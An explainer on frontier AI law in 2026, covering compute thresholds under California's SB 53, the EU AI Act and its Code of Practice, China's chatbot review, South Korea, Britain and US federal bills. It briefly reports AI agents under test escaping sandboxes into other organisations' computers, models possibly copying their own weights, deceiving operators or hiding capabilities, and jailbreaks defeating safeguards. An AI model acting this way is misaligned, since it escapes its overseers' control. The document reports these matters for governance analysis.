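On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The compute threshold may therefore miss them. According to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has since confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the state laws also count. A commenter on the post guessed that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold, but Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

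If even one of a company's models exceeds 10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with enough revenue must publish a safety framework, register in New York and Illinois if it develops or runs a frontier model there, and eventually pay for audits in Illinois. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has none of these duties, however capable its models are.

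Other duties apply only to individual frontier models: transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. A large developer might have trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer, more capable one with 9 × 10^25. It must have a framework because of the older model, but it can release the newer one without a transparency report. If the newer model caused a disaster, California would "encourage" the company to report the incident but would not require it to.

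The framework duty is less clear for the newer model. Under the law, the framework applies to the company's frontier models, but the penalty clause refers simply to a failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If a company promised in its framework to test every model, the attorney general could argue that it must keep this promise for smaller models too. The company would reply that the law never required the framework to cover them.

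The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 are an exception because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, with no minimum amount of compute. An employee of a frontier developer who works on critical safety risks is therefore protected by the act when reporting a catastrophic danger from the 9 × 10^25 model. Illinois uses the narrower definition for its whistleblowers, so an employee who reports such a danger from a model below the threshold seems to be unprotected there unless another law applies.

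Later training can push an existing model over the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25. Spending another 2 × 10^25 on an updated version brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the update needs a transparency report. A developer that trains a new model from scratch starts the count at zero. The laws do not specify whether to count the computing used to generate training data for a smaller model with a larger one.

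Outsiders cannot easily check these totals because the transparency report does not have to include them. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so critics who rely on such estimates could accuse a company of breaking a law that did not cover its model. Many developers publish system cards for smaller models anyway, but a developer that omits a card the law doesn't require has at most broken a promise.

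Legislators could lower the threshold, but this would bring in more models that pose little danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes that trade-off and argues for a definition that changes with the technology. A definition based on capability would fit the purpose better, but a developer might not know until after training whether the law applied. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this.

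A simpler fix would be to keep the threshold for identifying companies, but apply every duty to all of those companies' most capable models. California's whistleblower rules already work roughly this way. The change would not cover a company that never crosses the threshold, but it would close the gap for a developer like the one in the example.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when the law had been in effect for just over a month. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had ignored the framework by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its operators or hiding what it could do. The group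 read the framework as requiring these safeguards for models at that level.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no definitive test of such autonomy, but it said indirect tests and its own experts' judgement showed that the model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The Midas Project disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

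The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Only that office can seek a fine, so no court will decide which reading is right unless it sues. The complaint is therefore only evidence of a possible breach.

If a case reached court, good faith might not protect OpenAI. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for departing from a framework. A judge would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant on the day of release. OpenAI could also argue that the framework duty did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex if training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations.

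The dispute supports one argument for transparency laws, which is that they let outsiders check whether developers follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both its framework and a detailed safety report on the model. But the dispute also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to make the next framework less specific.

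## Binding rules in the European Union, China and South Korea

In California, a developer can limit its legal exposure by promising less in its safety framework. That works less well in the European Union, where the AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. China's procedure is stricter, since a chatbot must pass a government review before the public can use it. South Korea also has a frontier AI law, but its fines are very small. The European and Korean laws apply to American developers that want customers there. The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the Chinese rules mostly affect their Chinese competitors.

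### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

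Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers must use the Commission's template for the summary, listing their main data collections and giving an overview of the rest, as IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* explains. If they copied pages from the web, they must also name the sites that supplied the most material. An author can learn from the summary that a company used a particular collection of books, but usually not whether her book was in it.

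The Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, gives the legal definition. It covers risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's wide reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than the definition of catastrophic risk in the American state laws, because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

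The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would cross this line if its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The Claude models that fell below the American threshold in 2026 could still be well over the European one. The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, while the state laws do not mention that computing. This makes it harder for a developer to stay under the EU threshold by using a large model to generate training data for a smaller one.

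A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold because of its abilities, its number of users or other criteria. The Commission must know what the model can do before it uses this power, but the American state laws have no similar way to cover a powerful model that took little computing to train.

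A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training has finished. None of the three American states requires anything similar for an individual model. Article 55 of the Act then sets four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously
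- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it against attack and theft

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission lists the large-scale harms it has in mind, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties for general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk.

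### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

The Act does not specify how to evaluate a model or how many days a developer has to report an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, covers many such details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

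A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and send the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, it defines levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must then judge each model against these levels and proceed with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day of release.

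Unlike California's SB 53, the Code requires a company to set a limit and to stop if a model exceeds it, but the company chooses the limit. The AI Office can object that a limit is too lax to meet the Act's requirements, but it would have to show this without an official scale of acceptable risk.

The Code is more specific about incidents. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines, which depend on the harm:

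| Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to the environment, to property, or to people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company that had signed the Code would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not require. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life is stricter than anything in the Code. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that.

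A company must at least be able to stop criminals, other non-state attackers and its own insiders from stealing a model. Under the Code, possible insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own weights to another computer. The Code does not set a fixed minimum for defence against foreign intelligence services, which are probably the most capable thieves. Outside evaluators must normally test each new model, unless the company can show that the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release.

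About two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the whole Code by August 2025. No Chinese developer was among these first signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that the copyright provisions were an overreach and that other parts would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

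Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from the Act. Meta has to show by other means that it meets all its duties, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's in a "gap analysis". It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

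Signing the Code does not turn it into law. A company that signs and then misses a five-day deadline has broken a promise, but to fine it, the Commission must show that it also broke the Act, for example by failing to report "without undue delay". Signing makes this easier to show, because a company will struggle to argue that a delay was reasonable after agreeing in writing to a shorter one. Signing can also help the company, because the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

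### The gap before release

The Act is least clear about training, testing and internal use. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Another article exempts research, testing and development before release from the whole Act. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

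On that reading, a company could train an extremely powerful model, test it carelessly and let its engineers use it for a year, and the Act would not apply until the company offered the model to Europeans. A company that kept its best model for its own research would therefore have fewer duties than one that sold a weaker model to the public.

Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with such a wide exemption. The duty to notify can arise during training, and the European Commission tells companies to notify it "when developing" a model with systemic risk. Article 55, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. This duty would do little to reduce the risks of development if it began only after development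 had ended.

According to Recital 97, in the Act's introduction, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission says this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This view carries weight because the Commission enforces the Act. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot create duties, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

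One way to reconcile these provisions is to ask whether the company plans to release the model in Europe. If it does, it must notify the Commission and study the model's risks during development. A mishap in the laboratory might then be evidence that the company studied those risks badly, even if the test itself was exempt. If the company has no such plans, the case for applying the Act is much weaker.

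The model's history may also matter. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model with one life cycle. A company that sells a model in Europe and then tests an experimental version of it with weaker safeguards would therefore find it harder to claim that the model was not yet on the market than a company testing an entirely new model.

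The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent's escape from a sandbox into the real world does not fit this definition, because nobody planned it as a trial.

These questions became urgent after the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers argued in October that the research exemption put testing outside the Act, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking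 told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on the question.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU also postponed some of the Act's other rules in 2026, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay did not directly affect these powers.

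The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed them in an interview that week. Some later accounts give the date as 1 September, when the Commission discussed the requests at its midday press briefing (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

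In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the often-repeated figure of more than 30 companies refers to those that received questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said that some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

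The copyright requests are the best evidence so far that developers have ignored a binding European rule. Virkkunen said the requests went to companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only cursory summaries or none. But a missing summary is not always a breach, because developers have until August 2027 to publish one for models on the market before August 2025. The Commission has not yet found any company in breach.

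In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient. The European Commission confirms in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it asked about every containment breach by a model, any effect on the EU and the changes the companies had made since. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office contributed questions. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

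Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A formal investigation would not prove a breach either. A regulation that took effect on 10 August lets a company see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

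The Commission has spoken more forcefully in public. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53.

The AI Office may not be able to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain, other groups and two members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build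 the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and its test results. A company that understated its training compute could avoid the stricter duties, and the AI Office might have trouble finding out.

### China's review before launch

China has regulated public chatbots since 15 August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers general-purpose chatbots offered to the mainland public.

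The company first tests its own service against a national technical standard. It then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account that officials can use to question the chatbot. If the provincial office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the national regulator. The process can take months, and officials can send a company back to make changes. The national regulator publishes the names of the services that pass, and 302 had passed by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on a model that has passed can use a simpler local registration.

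A company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the filing is complete. Local regulators have ordered websites to stop offering chatbots that had not gone through this process. The regulator can also require changes or suspend a service after launch.

Under the 2024 version of the technical standard, a developer had to check a sample from each source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample was illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. To test the chatbot's answers, the developer drew at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A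 national standard with a similar structure replaced this version in November 2025.

The test questions had to cover 31 risks:

| Type of risk | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, or spreading terrorism, pornography or false information | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial wrongdoing, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 |
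| Violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy | 7 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 |

None of the 31 specifically covers helping someone build a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The 2024 text told developers to pay attention to such dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test or pass mark for them. A chatbot that contains detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens could therefore still pass. Discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre could cause a harmless chatbot to fail.

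The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They explicitly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules, much as an American company can.

Chinese policymakers have started to pay more attention to catastrophic risk. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it does not bind companies. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but do not give developers detailed duties. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing models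 for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out. But the government had also included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and did not produce a statute, so the announcement is weak evidence of what companies will have to do, or when.

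### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and also places duties on developers and on companies that offer AI services, including foreign ones whose services affect Korean users. Larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. Companies must tell people when a service uses generative AI and label the output. They have further duties if they use AI in areas such as health care, hiring or lending.

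The safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Under a government decree, they apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not have to wait for the ministry's agreement before releasing the system.

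This rule is narrower than Europe's, because the compute threshold is ten times as high and a system must also meet the other conditions. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met the test, which would mean that the most relevant part of the law initially applied to no one.

The penalties are also very light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. During this period it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. Bad publicity from breaking the law would probably hurt a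 large American developer more than the fine.

### Britain's preference for an international agreement

Britain has no equivalent statute. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not brought a bill to Parliament. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot compel them to take part. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead proposed an international agreement on human control of AI, which he calls the Manchester Compact and plans to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter. A developer that releases a dangerous model in Britain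 may break general laws, such as those on data protection or computer misuse, but no British law requires it to assess catastrophic risk before release.

### Which system comes closest to prior approval

China requires companies to get clearance from a public authority before they launch a chatbot. This is similar to what critics want when they call for something like a drug trial application for frontier models, but the review covers the wrong dangers. Officials mainly check what the chatbot says, and they do not require proof that the model cannot help with a biological attack. Their approval also comes only after training and any internal use.

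The EU's AI Act covers the dangers that worry these critics but lets companies release a model without permission. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. This power would be strong if officials used it in time. A notice during training could alert them to a new model, and they could then demand access and try to limit its release.

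However, the Commission has to take the initiative. The AI Act has no equivalent of the FDA's 30-day wait before a first human trial, so a developer can release a model after completing its own assessment, even if nobody at the AI Office has examined it. In October, Virkkunen was still urging companies to release their newest models only after they pass safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

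## Federal policy in the United States

No federal statute requires a developer to show a frontier model to the government before releasing it, and no federal agency has to approve the release. The US government mostly has to request access to a model, whereas the European Commission can demand it. Congress has considered several bills that would change this but has passed none. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two models that were already in use.

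### The reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that briefly created a general federal duty to report on frontier models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to explain how they protected the model's weights from theft and share their safety test results.

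The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was much lower, at 10^23 operations. Training Evo 2, the large DNA model, took about twenty times as many. But the duty applied to companies, not to non-profits such as Evo 2's main developer, and it had ended before the model came out in February 2025.

Biden's order let officials learn about a model while the developer was still training it, but did not let them stop its training or release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty ended with the order, so a developer that has since started a large training run without telling the federal government has not breached it.

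### Voluntary tests

The Commerce Department also tests models through CAISI, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the office access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

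In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured how well the models could help with biological research, hack into computers and write software. They also tested the Claude model against publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and most of them worked. Anthropic released the model in October. The institutes published this result in November and said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

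The agreements give CAISI no power to block a release after a poor test result. The tests can still make a product safer if the company chooses to fix the problems they find. In 2025 CAISI staff found flaws that would have let an attacker take control of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Trump added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public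 launch.

The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly. It bars using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

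Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the unpublished terms and submitted edits before the administration finished them in August, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The companies therefore helped to set the terms of their own tests, which is hard to avoid when participation is voluntary.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

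On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. In an August letter, five Democratic senators wrote that officials had acted over what was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

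The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. After private negotiations, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions four days later. OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

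The federal government can therefore sometimes take a model off the market without a licensing law. The clause against mandatory licensing limits only the voluntary scheme, not export-control powers. Trump had a point when he wrote in September that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But export law is poorly suited to making models safer. The directive concerned foreigners' access, so Americans could have kept using a model that officials considered dangerous if Anthropic had been able to identify which users were American.

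The senators asked which laws the administration was relying on, who makes these decisions and how a company can challenge them. They are the administration's political opponents, but their questions about process would matter under any president. The episode is evidence against the claim that AI companies ignore the government, because Anthropic obeyed at once even though doing so cut off all its customers.

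### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

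1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

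Banks organise their risk management in a similar way. On paper, the accord is stricter than California's SB 53, which does not require an outside audit or a board committee. The accord also applies during training.

The accord's wording is much weaker than a statute's. Companies "should implement" the four layers, which is closer to a recommendation than a duty. The accord names no penalty and no enforcer, and it does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. The public might not find out if a signatory never hired an auditor. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

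The signatories disagree with the White House about how much the accord achieves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Some of its promises could gain legal force sooner. If a company copied the four layers into its safety framework, California's attorney general could enforce them under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission, which has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer, could also bring a consumer-protection case against a company that advertised an audit it had never had. A company that did nothing and kept quiet about it would be much harder to pursue, as was also true under the voluntary commitments companies made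 in 2023 and 2024.

### Bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Board and required developers to provide access to their models 45 days before release. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. This quick procedure fails if a single senator objects, so the defeat does not show how a majority would have voted. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill.

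He had introduced a different bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that refused would owe at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, or at least $36.5 million a year. The bill would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at "tasks that pose a serious risk to national security", the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would include a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

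Cruz has been negotiating a bill of his own with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The power to block a release would be somewhat like the FDA's clinical hold on a drug trial, but the senators had not published a text or agreed how far the power should go.

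In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan are behind the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a milder bill that resembles California's law. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks. The main proposals differ most in how much power they would give officials over a model:

| Proposal | Main provision | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | Developers hand over weights at least 21 days before release | NSA |
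| Warner's September bill | Developers provide access 45 days before release | New AI Safety Board |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Duty of care; officials could block a release | Probably the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks | Commerce Department |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Government tests advanced models | Energy Department |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Powerful models need a "kill switch"; officials could order shutdowns | Department of Homeland Security |

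Lawmakers disagree about which agency should be responsible. Trahan told an audience in September that she wants the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to take responsibility "out in the open". Warner's July bill would rely on the NSA, which has far more experience with hacking and secret material but is much less open to public scrutiny.

Critics object to both the overall approach and the details. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, argues that companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead over China. None of the bills in the table would impose a general moratorium, although a power to block releases could slow some companies down. Trump has dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax". The technology industry group NetChoice broadly supported an earlier House draft but said that its audits and data-sharing rules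 could expose trade secrets, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Lawmakers could address this by limiting who sees the material, as Illinois does for its auditors.

By late September, the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled. Cruz said his committee could not consider a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December, Congress had still not passed any of these bills. Any that do not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

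The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections could help some of the bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still block with a veto any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers.

### Attempts to override state laws

Many Republicans have put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into passing a federal one. In 2025 they tried to use a budget bill to ban states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Semafor attributes the failure to opposition among Republicans. A second attempt that November, reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), also failed.

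In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a national standard. In January, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, gave Congress few details of the standard (Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026)). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade Congress to override the state laws or a judge to strike them down.

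The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law covers discrimination by algorithms, for example in hiring, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois.

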